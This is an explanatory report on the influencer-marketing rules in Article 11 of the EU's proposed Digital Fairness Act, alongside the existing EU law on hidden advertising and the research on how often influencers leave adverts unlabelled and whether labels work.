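# Influencer marketing rules in the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

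## What is the Digital Fairness Act, and what would it ask of influencers?

The Digital Fairness Act (DFA) is a proposed European Union law on how businesses may advertise and sell to consumers. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published the proposal on 11 November 2026 as COM(2026) 1100. The DFA would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling since 2005, and add more specific rules, most of them for practices that developed online. Article 11 covers influencer marketing, in which people use their popularity with an audience to promote products for payment. Influencers would have to tell their audience when a post is commercial and would be barred from some promotions. The businesses that hire them would have to ensure that they comply.

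None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the 27 member states sit, still have to agree on a text, and they can change any part of it.

### How influencer marketing works

A brand pays an influencer to promote its products. The brand can be any business, such as a cosmetics multinational, a betting site or a two-person candle shop. The influencer's audience came for something other than advertising, such as make-up lessons, football talk or family life. Often an agency finds suitable influencers for the brand, negotiates the price and draws up the contract. The platform, such as Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, carries the post and usually has no part in the deal.

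Brands pay influencers in several ways. A skincare company selling a new cream can pay an influencer a flat fee for one video. It can also give them free cream or a spa weekend, either under a contract that specifies what they must post or in the hope that they will post something. Or it can give them a personal discount code and pay them a percentage commission on each order that uses it, though followers may see the code as a favour. Many deals combine these forms of payment. An influencer who launches their own cream is both brand and influencer.

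Television viewers recognise a commercial break and discount its claims accordingly. But a paid recommendation on Instagram appears in the same feed and the same voice as the unpaid posts around it, so followers who don't know about the payment have no reason to discount what it says. In a survey for the Commission, 45% of consumers had noticed what looked like paid promotion without a clear label, according to the law firm Freshfields, which also points to influencers who promote scams or dangerous products. Shortly before the proposal came out, Hutmacher, Naderer and colleagues (2026) warned in *Geplante EU-Regeln für gerechte digitale Märkte*, a set of statements by German-speaking researchers and lawyers, that influencers' marketing can sway what people buy. They also saw gaps in the law that the DFA could close.

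Those gaps are narrower than they may sound, because EU law already prohibits hidden advertising. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), which briefs members of the Parliament, the problem is that the relevant rules are scattered across consumer, digital and audiovisual law, and it is not always clear which party to a deal is responsible for what. For example, a follower who buys a useless cream after watching an unlabelled video may not know whether to complain about the influencer, the agency or the brand.

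EU consumer law places its duties on traders. A trader is anyone, including an individual, who acts for purposes of their business or profession, or on behalf of someone who does. Influencers already count as traders, according to the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*, a comparison of audit reports on large platforms. This is clear for someone who lives off brand deals, but less clear for a student who gets a free lipstick twice a year.

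Article 11 of the Commission's proposal places duties on influencers and the traders that use them, while platforms' main role is to supply a labelling tool. In July 2026, 15 advocacy groups had called for the DFA to force platforms to label influencer marketing clearly, as MLex reported in *EU online commerce law must force clear labeling of influencer marketing* (2026).

### From a directive to a regulation

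The UCPD is a directive, which sets a result that each member state must pass its own law to achieve. A shopper in Lisbon who complains about a hidden advert therefore relies on the Portuguese law that implements the UCPD, while a shopper in Warsaw relies on the Polish one. A regulation is itself the law in every member state from the day it starts to apply, "with no national implementing laws" (Freshfields, *Navigating the EU’s Digital Fairness Act*).

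The DFA would be a regulation. In the explanatory memorandum to its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Commission gives harmonisation as a reason for switching to a regulation. It says one text would replace 27 national regimes and leave less room for authorities and courts to interpret the same rule differently.

This change of form is separate from full harmonisation, under which member states may not set weaker or stricter rules than the EU's within their scope. Either a directive or a regulation can impose full harmonisation, and the UCPD, a directive, already does. The change would therefore not by itself place a tighter limit on national rules. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a legal commentary from the day after the proposal's publication, notes that the existing exceptions would survive. These allow stricter national rules on financial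 services, land and buildings, doorstep selling and commercial excursions.

The same commentary treats harmonisation as the official reason and enforcement as the more important one. National authorities currently enforce consumer law. The Commission wants to pursue some large cross-border cases itself, but it can only enforce provisions that apply directly. Its memorandum describes the conversion into a regulation as "a legal precondition" for centralising enforcement in specific cases. Which motive weighed more is a matter of judgement, but the enforcement plan could not work without the conversion, whereas the UCPD has operated for two decades with 27 national versions.

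The first of the proposal's two parts, the conversion, would repeal the UCPD and re-enact its substance: the general ban on unfair practices, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and the blacklist, an annex of practices that count as unfair in all circumstances. An authority only has to show that a trader used a blacklisted practice, whereas for most other practices it must also assess whether the conduct was likely to distort consumers' decisions.

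The second part is a new chapter on digital fairness, Chapter III, which contains nearly twenty fairly specific obligations by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's count. Its subjects include influencer marketing, manipulative interface design ("dark patterns"), addictive design, personalised advertising and pricing, in-game currencies, and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Article 5(4)(c) ties the chapter to the older law by making any breach of the chapter unfair in itself. An influencer who left out a label that Article 11 required would therefore be in much the same position as a trader who had done something on the blacklist, and nobody would need to show that the omission misled anyone.

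The Commission could also add dark patterns to the blacklist later by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that it adopts under powers given to it by Parliament and the Council. This power is in Articles 10 and 17 of the draft, outside the article on influencers. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the power but would extend it to the whole blacklist.

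They also think "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation" would be a more accurate name, because the DFA would govern unfair practices towards consumers in shops and on doorsteps as well as online. The long official title, which refers to fair commercial practices "in the offline and digital single market", supports their view. Like the UCPD today, the DFA would apply to any trader who targets consumers in the EU, including an influencer in London or Dubai who sells to followers in France.

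Two further proposals came out on the same day. COM(2026) 1110, a directive, would simplify parts of the Consumer Rights Directive and the ePrivacy Directive, for instance by reducing the information traders must give before repeat in-app purchases. COM(2026) 1120 would replace the regulation on cross-border cooperation between national consumer authorities, and would let the Commission investigate and impose fines in large cases. The DFA also relies on the EU KIDS Act, a separate September 2026 proposal on children's online safety.

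The Commission expects the reforms to save consumers up to €13.7 billion a year, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026). That sum covers everything from hidden fees to subscription traps, so it doesn't measure what the influencer rules alone would save.

### The road to the proposal

When the EU adopted the UCPD in 2005, there was no influencer trade to regulate. By May 2024 the Council had adopted conclusions inviting the Commission and the member states to encourage influencers to behave responsibly towards their audiences and to take account of the effect on minors. According to Kontosakou, a lawyer at Goodwin Procter, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen then asked Michael McGrath, the commissioner for consumer protection, to prepare the DFA. Her mission letter to him, dated 17 September 2024, listed marketing by social media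 influencers among the practices to tackle, along with dark patterns, addictive design and online profiling.

On 3 October 2024, the Commission published its Fitness Check of EU consumer law on digital fairness. This was a joint evaluation of the UCPD, the Consumer Rights Directive and the directive on unfair contract terms, covering 2017 to 2023. It found the three directives still relevant and necessary, but with gaps and legal uncertainties. The Commission's 2026 memorandum begins with the positive findings, while the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*, a page that tracks the act's progress, stresses that the laws had "only partially achieved" their aims and lists weak enforcement and diverging national approaches among the causes.

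A public consultation then opened on 17 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *Paving the way for the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), and ran until 24 October. Consumer organisations asked for tighter rules, while platforms such as TikTok saw very little need for them. At that point observers expected a proposal in the third quarter of 2026. The Commission's work programme later scheduled it for the fourth, and the Commission published it on 11 November.

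By then, Parliament and the Council, which must now decide on the proposal, had both asked for something similar. Parliament had passed resolutions calling for a law that would cover influencer marketing, among other things, and in February 2026 the Council had recognised "the need to address existing regulatory gaps". These statements do not commit either institution to the wording of Article 11.

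The proposal goes through the ordinary legislative procedure, in which Parliament and Council each adopt a position and then must agree on identical wording. Neither had taken a position at the time of publication, and no committee vote or Council decision had been reported by early December 2026. Lobbying began at once. In a statement of 12 November, published as EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the trade associations Ecommerce Europe, EuroCommerce and Independent Retail Europe urged legislators to focus on enforcement and genuine gaps, and to avoid placing new burdens on compliant businesses.

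The DFA would start to apply 12 months after it enters into force, under Article 40. If it entered into force in January 2028, for example, influencers would have to follow Article 11 from January 2029. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers a year short for a law that would make businesses redesign interfaces across the consumer internet. The adjustment looks lighter for influencers, who would mostly have to label posts and turn down certain jobs. Brands and agencies with hundreds of running contracts would have more to do.

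### Article 11 in outline

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog and Sibony and colleagues both set out the contents of the article, and their accounts agree.

- **Article 11(1):** Influencers would have to disclose commercial intent clearly, prominently and unambiguously in each communication, using the term "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration".
- **Article 11(2):** On online platforms within the scope of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU regulation of 2022 on the duties of platforms and other intermediaries, influencers would have to disclose with the platform declaration tool, the function that Article 26(2) of the DSA makes platforms offer for declaring a post commercial.
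- **Article 11(3):** Influencers could not directly urge minors to buy or to pester their parents, hide commercial intent (in particular where minors make or appear in the content), or present products as suitable for minors when they are not.
- **Article 11(4) and (5):** Influencers could not promote dangerous products or products that the law bars from advertising.
- **Article 11(6):** Brands and other traders that use influencers' services would have to ensure, by contract or other appropriate means, that the influencer complies.

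The proposal would also relax one rule for influencers. An "invitation to purchase", roughly an advert that tells consumers enough about a product and its price for them to buy it, normally has to include the trader's geographical address. Article 7(4) would exempt traders who do not sell directly to consumers, including influencers, so those who work from home would not have to publish their home address.

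## What did EU law and guidance already require?

EU law has prohibited hidden advertising since December 2007, when member states had to start applying the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD). EU consumer law has no provisions specifically about influencers, so the directive covers them only through its general rules for all traders. The Commission has issued guidance on how those rules apply to sponsored posts, but courts do not have to follow it.

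### How the UCPD prohibits hidden advertising

Suppose a skincare company pays an influencer €2,000 for a video praising its cream, and the influencer posts it without mentioning the fee. The video could breach several rules in the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005). These rules differ mainly in how much an authority has to prove.

The broadest is the general clause in Article 5(2), under which a commercial practice is unfair if it meets two conditions. It must fall short of professional diligence, the standard of skill and care that consumers may reasonably expect from a trader. It must also materially distort consumers' economic behaviour, or be likely to. A practice does this when it impairs consumers' ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to take one they would not otherwise have taken, such as buying the cream.

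The consumer in this test is an imaginary average person, "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Courts decide for themselves how that person would probably react, and don't need survey evidence. If a practice targets a particular group, they consider an average member of that group instead. A hint that would let most adults recognise a video as advertising may therefore not be enough in a video for 12-year-olds.

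Articles 6 and 7 set out more specific rules on misleading practices. An authority that proves a breach of either does not have to examine professional diligence separately.

Article 6 covers misleading actions, which are false statements, or true ones that the trader presents deceptively, about certain listed subjects. These subjects include sponsorship and the motives for a commercial practice. An influencer who said "nobody is paying me for this" in the skincare video would be making a false statement about both.

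Article 7 is the central provision because hidden advertising usually omits information rather than stating something false. Under Article 7(2), traders mislead by omission if they fail to make their commercial intent clear, the context does not already reveal it, and the failure is likely to change the average consumer's decision. A video on the skincare company's own account may need no label because its purpose is obvious, but the same video on the influencer's account does need one. Article 7(3) requires courts to allow for limits of space or time in the medium, but this can hardly excuse a missing label, since even a very short video has room for the word "ad".

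In *Influencer marketing as a potentially unfair commercial practice*, the law professor Luzak considers it easier to prove an effect on consumers' decisions than to prove that the influencer is a trader, because market research already shows that influencers affect what people buy.

An authority doesn't have to prove any such effect for practices on the blacklist. Point 11 bans using editorial content in the media to promote a product when a trader has paid for the promotion and the content doesn't make that clear. The directive calls this "advertorial", a term from newspapers and magazines, so it is not obvious that a TikTok video qualifies. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "editorial content" broadly and has held that payment doesn't have to be in money. The Commission thinks influencers' posts can sometimes count as editorial content, but Luzak points out that it gives no examples.

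Point 22 bans traders from posing as consumers or giving the impression that they are not acting as traders. An influencer who reviewed the cream as if they were an ordinary customer would breach it. Since May 2022, point 23c has also banned fake consumer reviews and endorsements, including those a trader commissions from someone else. The UCPD also prohibits buying fake likes and followers, according to Freshfields' *Digital Fairness Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 4* (2025). Point 28 bans adverts that directly urge children to buy.

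The unlabelled skincare video could therefore breach Article 7(2), point 11 and point 22 at once. An authority would probably rely on the blacklist if it could, and fall back on Article 7(2) if a court might doubt that the video was editorial content or that the influencer had posed as a consumer.

### What the 2021 guidance adds

The UCPD does not specify how often someone must promote products to become a trader, whether a free lipstick makes a post commercial, or where on the screen a label should go. The Commission tried to answer such questions in guidance it adopted on 17 December 2021 to replace a 2016 version. It explains in the introduction to the German edition, *Leitlinien zur Auslegung und Anwendung der Richtlinie 2005/29/EG* (2021), that only EU legislation has legal force. Any binding interpretation must come from the directive's text and the Court of Justice's rulings. The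 guidance does not commit the Commission to the same position in a later court case.

**Who is a trader.** The guidance describes an influencer as a person or "virtual entity" (a digital character that a trader controls) with greater than average reach on a platform. An influencer is a trader if they promote products "on a frequent basis", regardless of their reach. Someone with 20,000 followers and a brand deal every week would qualify. A film star with 20 million followers and a single deal might not, but could still fall under the UCPD for acting on behalf of the brand.

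Luzak objects that the Commission leaves all the key terms vague. It does not explain what "frequent" means, how to calculate average reach, or when an influencer acts on a brand's behalf. On the last question, Luzak suggests that Dutch courts could borrow from an October 2021 opinion on a pyramid scheme by the public prosecutor's office at the Dutch Supreme Court. Its criteria included whether a participant had played a central role in bringing others in, had explained how the service worked, and had received a bonus when others joined. An influencer who demonstrates a product and earns commission through a discount code would meet at least two of these criteria.

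Under the Commission's guidance, a post is commercial if the influencer receives any benefit for the promotion, with or without a contract, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's analysis, *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025). Besides money, the Commission lists discounts, partnership arrangements, commission from affiliate links (which track the sales an influencer generates), free products, trips, invitations to events and unsolicited gifts.

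Unsolicited gifts are the most debatable item on the list. Point 11 of the blacklist applies where a trader "has paid for the promotion", and it is hard to call an unrequested cream payment for a video the trader did not order. Article 7(2) fits better because it depends on commercial intent rather than payment.

A disclosure must be clear and appropriate, taking into account the medium, the context, and the label's placement, timing, duration, language and target audience. According to Luzak, the Commission rejects a hashtag at the very end of a long Instagram caption, a TikTok post that merely tags the brand, and a notice that followers see only after clicking "read more". Each post needs its own label, so an influencer cannot rely on a profile that says they are a brand ambassador. The Commission concedes that even a clear label may not fully work, because average consumers are likely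 to see an influencer's endorsement as at least partly personal.

The guidance also requires influencers to disclose commercial intent when they promote their own products. It cites a Swedish case in which an influencer promoted products on Instagram from a company where she was chief executive, main shareholder and only board member. The court found the posts misleading because she had not highlighted their commercial intent. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took the opposite view in September 2021. According to Osborne Clarke, it reasoned that influencers promoting their own company need no special label because the commercial intent is already apparent from the circumstances. The UCPD makes an exception for intent that is apparent from the context, and the two courts differed on how broadly the exception applies. The guidance came out three months after the German ruling but could not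 overturn it.

The Commission also warns that influencers who exploit their followers' trust may be using "undue influence", which Articles 8 and 9 of the UCPD prohibit as an aggressive practice. The warning mainly concerns minors and other vulnerable followers, and Luzak finds it unclear whether it applies to influencers with adult audiences. In its guidance, the Commission adds that brands can be liable for the posts they commission.

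### The Influencer Legal Hub and the CPC network's principles

Few influencers will read a notice of more than a hundred pages in the EU's Official Journal, so in October 2023 the Commission launched the Influencer Legal Hub, a website with training videos, short legal briefs and summaries of court cases. The site's main page, *European consumer law and influencer marketing* (European Commission, 2023), credits academics from Utrecht University and the University of Leeds with helping to develop the consumer law material.

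The European Commission's brief on labelling, *How to Disclose Advertising on Social Media* (2023), requires disclosure whether the influencer receives money, free products or commission. It tells influencers to check that the audience will understand beyond doubt that the content is advertising and can easily see the label. The brief suggests putting the word "advertising" in a caption or hashtag, and calls the platform's own labelling feature the easiest option. Mentioning the deal only inside the video is risky, because people who stop watching early will miss it.

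On unsolicited packages, the Hub is more cautious than the guidance. It says that companies send them hoping for publicity, even though they know not every recipient will post, so "it's better to consider" labelling the resulting content as advertising. This reads more like advice on avoiding trouble than a statement of what the law requires.

Traders also have duties beyond labelling. According to another brief, the European Commission's *European Consumer Law and Influencer Marketing* (2023), one-person businesses have the same obligations as big technology companies. Influencers who sell their own products online must give their contact details and accept returns within 14 days. They may not advertise recalled products, and the Commission advises them to check Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous non-food goods, before accepting a deal.

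The CPC network, in which national consumer authorities cooperate with the Commission on cross-border infringements, has adopted "5 Key Principles on Social Media Marketing Disclosures". According to the European Commission, the Hub reflects the network's position. Neither the principles nor the Hub can create legal duties, but the network's members open investigations, so an influencer who follows their shared view is less likely to end up in a dispute.

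The Hub also links to national guidelines from consumer authorities in eleven member states and Norway, and warns influencers that these authorities' expectations may differ from those of the advertising industry's self-regulatory bodies. Those bodies are members of the European Advertising Standards Alliance (EASA). EASA's *BPR on Influencer Marketing 2023*, a set of recommendations, looks mainly at whether the brand compensated the influencer and whether it had control over the content, though other signs of marketing intent can also count. Under the Commission's guidance, by contrast, a brand can be liable even if it has no editorial control.

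Self-regulatory codes are voluntary, but the UCPD gives them some legal force. Under Article 6(2)(b), traders who advertise that they follow a code and then break a firm and verifiable commitment in it commit a misleading practice if this is likely to affect consumers' decisions. This rule could matter more as certification spreads. By mid-2025, self-regulatory bodies in seven member states had launched training or certification for influencers.

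### What the E-Commerce and audiovisual directives add

The E-Commerce Directive of 2000 also applies to some influencer posts. It requires online commercial communications to be clearly identifiable as such, which largely duplicates Article 7(2) of the UCPD. It also requires the person or company behind the communication to be identifiable. A post labelled "advertisement" that doesn't indicate who is behind it could therefore meet the first requirement but fail the second.

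Article 7(5) of the UCPD treats the information that other EU laws require in advertising as "material", meaning that consumers need it to make an informed decision. The directive's list of these requirements includes Articles 5 and 6 of the E-Commerce Directive. An influencer who leaves out information required by those articles can therefore breach both directives.

The Audiovisual Media Services Directive (AVMSD) began as a law for television broadcasters, and a 2018 amendment extended it to video-sharing platforms such as YouTube. According to Osborne Clarke, anyone who uploads a video to such a platform has to declare whether it contains commercial communications. Influencers also have to follow the rules for media services if they qualify as media services themselves, which requires them to engage in significant economic activity, have editorial control over their content, and address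 the general public.

Those rules include bans, such as those on advertising cigarettes or prescription medicines, which go beyond the UCPD's restrictions on misleading adverts. But it is not obvious when a YouTuber counts as a media service. Italy applies its version of the rules to influencers with at least 500,000 followers on one platform, or an average of a million monthly views there. Influencers below both thresholds still have to follow the UCPD.

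The DSA adds the platform declaration tool but no new bans on what influencers may post. The table below shows how the texts fit together.

| Text | What it contributes on hidden advertising | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|
| UCPD | Traders must make commercial intent clear | Binding through national laws |
| E-Commerce Directive | Adverts, and whoever is behind them, must be identifiable | Binding through national laws |
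| AVMSD | Uploaders declare adverts in videos; some influencers must follow media rules | Binding through national laws |
| DSA | Platforms must offer a declaration tool | Binding directly |
| 2021 guidance | The Commission's interpretation of the UCPD | Not binding |
| CPC principles | The consumer authorities' shared position on disclosure | Not binding |
| Influencer Legal Hub | Practical advice for influencers, agencies and brands | Not binding |
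| Self-regulatory codes | The advertising industry's own standards | Voluntary, with some effect through the UCPD |

The four binding laws overlap but rarely conflict, since all of them aim to let people recognise advertising. If the UCPD does conflict with a more specific EU rule on unfair practices, its Article 3(4) gives priority to the specific rule. The overlap causes more trouble in practice, because a consumer authority usually applies the UCPD and a media authority the AVMSD. An influencer with a large YouTube channel may therefore have to satisfy two regulators in the same country about the same video.

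### Did the EU need new rules?

The Commission bases its main argument for new rules on its 2024 Fitness Check. Freshfields reports that the Commission found consumer law provides a general basis for tackling hidden advertising by influencers but is "insufficiently precise" to deal with every concern about social media commerce. Courts, authorities and national guidelines differ on which words a label should use and how prominent it should be. For example, if an influencer with followers in Germany and Sweden launched their own cream, the German ruling would let them omit a label that the Swedish one would require.

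The Court of Justice could in theory settle such differences, but Osborne Clarke noted in September 2025 that the Court had not yet ruled on the matter. The Commission can't settle them with more guidance, since national courts are free to disagree with it.

According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, the Commission's Fitness Check attributed problems with influencer marketing partly to a lack of specific obligations for influencers and partly to uncertainty about the responsibilities of others, such as the brands whose products influencers promote. It also found that voluntary codes of conduct were not enough.

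In the Commission's consultation for the Fitness Check, 58% of respondents supported clearer definitions of influencers and clearer obligations for everyone involved in a deal, according to Freshfields. Some respondents wanted to turn parts of the 2021 guidance into binding law. BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, had already called for new rules in a 2023 paper subtitled "Time to regulate influencer marketing", and also asked for better enforcement of the existing ones. Osborne Clarke considered new rules sensible because a single standard would give everyone more legal certainty.

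The opposing view is that the existing law is good enough and only needs to be enforced. The Commission listed stronger enforcement as an option in its 2025 consultation on the DFA. The platforms that saw little need for tighter rules in that consultation come close to this view. So do the retail associations that commented on the proposal, although they were discussing the whole DFA rather than influencers.

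National cases lend this view some support, since authorities evidently can punish hidden advertising without a special law on influencers. The European Commission lists four criminal cases in Denmark in which influencers were fined 15,000 to 50,000 kroner (roughly €2,000 to €6,700) for failing to disclose commercial intent. In Norway, which also applies the UCPD, four Instagram stories led to a penalty of €80,000.

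Some influencers may leave out labels because they don't know that a free hotel stay counts as payment, or because they have read conflicting advice about where to put the hashtag. A clearer law would help them. Others know the rules but expect a labelled post to sell less and doubt that anyone will check. A new law would do little to change their behaviour unless it made them more likely to get caught.

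The case for new rules is therefore strongest for unsolicited gifts, influencers' own brands, the wording of labels and the division of responsibility between influencer and brand. The most blatant conduct, such as the €2,000 skincare video, is already illegal everywhere in the EU, so better enforcement would matter more there than another prohibition.

Even focusing only on enforcement would require some new legislation if the Commission were given a role, because that role depends on converting the UCPD into a regulation. But legislators could convert it without adopting Article 11, so the enforcement argument supports the first part of the DFA more strongly than it supports special rules for influencers.

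## How often is influencer advertising hidden, and do labels help?

Hidden advertising is common. When European authorities checked influencers for a report published in 2024, only one in five consistently labelled their adverts. Researchers who count individual posts mostly find more unlabelled adverts than labelled ones. Labels tell followers that a post is an advert, which many would otherwise miss, but there is much less evidence on whether labels change what people buy.

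### The 2024 sweep

On 14 February 2024 the Commission published the results of a "sweep", a coordinated check by national authorities for the same kind of infringement. Consumer authorities from 22 member states, Norway and Iceland examined posts by 576 influencers. According to the European Commission's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities...* (2024), 97% of the influencers posted commercial content, but only 20% systematically disclosed that it was advertising. The authorities also found that 38% did not use the platforms' own labels, and that only 36% had registered as traders.

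These percentages count influencers, not posts. Someone who labelled 19 adverts and forgot the twentieth would presumably fall outside the 20% group, as would someone who never labelled any. The sweep therefore doesn't show that 80% of influencers' adverts are hidden.

The results also depend on which accounts the authorities chose. Of the 576 influencers, 572 had posts on Instagram, 334 on TikTok and 224 on YouTube, according to CosmeticOBS's *Influencers in the sights of the European Commission*, a trade-press article, so the results are most informative about influencers who use Instagram. They would hold for European influencers in general only if the authorities had picked accounts at random, but authorities looking for infringements have good reason to pick prominent ones. Still, 24 countries took part and four in five influencers did not label advertising consistently, which is good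 evidence that the problem is widespread.

Labelling may have improved since then, at least in places. Hungary's authority reports better labelling by 2026.

### Counting hidden adverts

Researchers usually can't demand to see an influencer's contracts, as an authority can, so they have to infer from the post itself whether someone paid for it. *Across Platforms and Languages* (2024), a study of Dutch influencers on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, warns that this always involves some subjective judgement. Laws also tend to require disclosure in abstract terms, so researchers have to devise their own tests for an adequate label. Two careful studies of the same posts could therefore produce different figures for how much advertising is hidden.

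*Influencer Self-Disclosure Practices on Instagram* (Bertaglia, Goanta and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed comparison between countries. It covers 100 accounts each from Brazil, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, and just over a million posts from October 2010 to September 2022. Half the accounts had more than 500,000 followers and half had fewer. But the researchers worked down from the top of a list sorted by follower count, so even the smaller accounts had around half a million followers on average. The data don't include Instagram Stories or people with a few thousand followers who occasionally receive free products.

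They first counted the posts disclosed as adverts, either by a term such as "#ad" or "sponsored" or by Instagram's "paid partnership" label. To find hidden adverts, they trained a language model to tell the captions of labelled adverts from other captions. They removed the disclosure terms first, so the model had to learn what advertising copy looks like. They then ran it on all the unlabelled posts, and it classified 123,600 as adverts. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

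| Country | Labelled adverts (share of all posts) | Probable hidden adverts (share of all posts) | Hidden adverts as a share of all adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 16.4% | 4.6% | 22% |
| Brazil | 2.2% | 12.3% | 85% |
| United States | 1.9% | 13.4% | 88% |
| Netherlands | 1.2% | 15.4% | 93% |
| All four | 3.5% | 12.3% | 78% |

The figures for hidden adverts are rough estimates made by a model. To test the model, the researchers had fifteen master's students in law and technology read the captions of 1,210 American posts, half of them labelled and half not, and decide which were sponsored. The model found 151 of the 224 hidden adverts that the students had identified, or 67%. The students classed 37% of the unlabelled posts in their sample as sponsored, while the model classed only about 14% of all unlabelled American posts that way. Either the students classed too many posts as sponsored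 or the model missed many that were. The students did make mistakes, since all of them agreed on only 58% of the posts in a trial round. The researchers did not run this test for the other three countries.

A cruder check that doesn't rely on the model supports the same conclusion. Bertaglia and colleagues compiled a list of brands that influencers had tagged as paying partners and looked for every post that mentioned one of them. Only 25% of those 51,600 posts carried a disclosure. The rest can't all be hidden adverts, because people also mention brands such as Adidas without being paid.

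Estimates for Twitter (now X) are even higher. In *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, Ershov, He and Seiler (2025) analysed more than 100 million posts across many brands and estimated that 96% of sponsored posts had no disclosure. Under their lower-bound classification, the share was 82%. It fell only slightly over time, even though enforcement of the disclosure rules became stronger.

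Some figures look contradictory because they are percentages of different things. An earlier study by Zarei and colleagues, which Bertaglia's team cites, estimated that 17.7% of Instagram posts were undisclosed adverts. That is a share of all posts, not just adverts, so it can be compared with the 12.3% in the table. The 96% for Twitter is a share of adverts only. Mathur and colleagues also looked only at adverts. They studied 2.6 million English-language publications on YouTube and Pinterest and found that about 10% of the content with affiliate links had any disclosure.

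None of these studies covers the EU as a whole, and the Instagram data end in 2022. But unlabelled adverts outnumber labelled ones nearly everywhere researchers have looked.

### Why Germany is different

Germany and the Netherlands both apply the UCPD, but the estimated share of hidden adverts was 22% in one and 93% in the other, a gap that the directive's wording can't explain.

Bertaglia and colleagues attribute it mainly to stricter regulation in Germany, where people had brought many court cases over undisclosed advertising. Dutch courts had not yet ruled on influencers under the same rules. The researchers acknowledge that other factors could matter, such as how mature the market is and how easily influencers can get legal advice.

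Some of the German labels were probably unnecessary. A few lower courts had said that influencers should label every post because their accounts are commercial, and law firms advised clients to be cautious. Labels on unpaid posts would make German influencers seem to disclose more of their paid posts than they did. But labelled and hidden adverts together made up 21% of German posts, compared with 15% to 17% in the other countries. Even if unnecessary labels explained all of that difference, German influencers would still have labelled a far larger share of their real adverts than influencers in the other countries.

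The labels were also unevenly spread, with 17% of the German accounts producing 80% of them. A small group of influencers therefore accounts for much of the German result.

Labelling became common in Germany before the law was clear, which matters to the debate over whether the EU needs clearer rules or better enforcement. The share of German posts with a disclosure reached 35% by October 2018, almost three years before the Federal Court of Justice settled several disputed points in September 2021. Influencers' fear of being taken to court is a likelier cause than clear rules. This suggests that Article 11 would achieve little in countries where nobody checks for compliance, though clear rules could still help influencers avoid unnecessary labels.

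### Do followers notice and understand labels?

Labels can help because many consumers do not detect a sponsorship deal without disclosure. This finding comes from the research on Twitter, as reported in INFORMS's *New Study Finds that Over 95% of Sponsored Influencer Posts on Twitter...* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher.

Viewers also have to understand a label. Mathur and colleagues found that some types of disclosure on YouTube and Pinterest worked better than others, and that users had particular trouble understanding those that gave no explanation. The label "affiliate link", for instance, is of little use to someone who doesn't know that the influencer earns money from purchases made through the link. This supports prescribing plain terms, as Article 11 would.

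The position of a label probably also matters. Influencers often put disclosure hashtags at the end of a caption, which followers see only if they open the full text. Bertaglia and colleagues found that captions on adverts were nearly twice as long as those on other posts, which makes this problem worse. German influencers mostly used ordinary words rather than hashtags and placed them near the start. However, the researchers rated visibility by where the label appeared and did not test whether followers had seen it.

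They consider Instagram's "paid partnership" label the most visible option, because it appears above the photo or video. Yet influencers used it for only 31% of labelled posts in Brazil, 27% in the Netherlands, 10% in the United States and 3% in Germany. One possible reason is the name, which seems to exclude someone who got a free hotel stay instead of money. Article 11 would require influencers to use the platform's tool, so habits might change most in Germany, where labelling is already best.

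People may overlook even a well-placed label. In statements that Science Media Center Germany published two days before the proposal, the psychologist Fabian Hutmacher describes how feeds reward people only now and then with an entertaining or informative video, which makes them more likely to keep scrolling in the hope that the next one will be good. Someone scrolling this way may look at each post for a second or two, which leaves little time to read a small line of grey text.

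### Do labels put followers off?

Influencers often hesitate to label adverts because they expect labels to reduce likes and comments, which brands use to decide what a post is worth. Studies have reached conflicting results on whether labels have this effect.

Bertaglia and colleagues found that labelled adverts received about 56,300 likes and comments on average, compared with 52,000 for probable hidden adverts. Posts that were not adverts generally received more than either. The researchers conclude that followers respond less to advertising, and that disclosing it properly does not necessarily reduce engagement further. Waltenrath, whom they cite, similarly found that adverts get about 75% as much engagement as regular posts.

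But the overall average combines opposite results from different countries. Labelled adverts did better than hidden ones in Brazil and worse in Germany and the United States, while the difference in the Netherlands was negligible. A few stars also raise the averages. In March 2018, nine sponsored posts by the Brazilian singer Anitta brought in almost 13% of that month's total engagement. If stars like Anitta are more likely to label their adverts, labels will look harmless even if ordinary influencers lose some of their audience by using them.

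Ershov and Mitchell partly avoided this problem by comparing posts by 12,000 influencers in Germany and Spain before and after changes in regulation. After Germany tightened its disclosure rules, engagement with disclosed posts fell substantially. This is better evidence of a label's effect than a comparison between influencers who chose to label and those who didn't, because it follows a change in the rules. It is also consistent with the German and American averages in the newer study. Together, the findings suggest that labels reduce engagement for at least some influencers, and that famous influencers are less affected.

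A fall in engagement hurts the influencer, but it may mean that the label is working, because a follower who sees "advertisement" and scrolls on has used the information as the law intends. The fall also means that honest influencers lose out to those who hide their deals, unless the authorities catch offenders often enough to cancel the advantage.

### Buying decisions and children

Likes are a poor guide to purchases. A follower might like a labelled video out of loyalty without buying the advertised product, or buy it without interacting with the post.

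Digitec's *Vlog or advert study proves effect of hidden influencer advertising*, an article in an online retailer's magazine, reports a Swiss study in which only around 5% of respondents said they had bought a specific product in the previous three months because an influencer recommended it. The article suggests that the main effect is long-term brand awareness. People may forget or deny that an influencer persuaded them, so the true share of buyers is probably higher. The figure covers influencers' recommendations in general, so it doesn't show how many of those buyers would have decided differently if they had seen a label.

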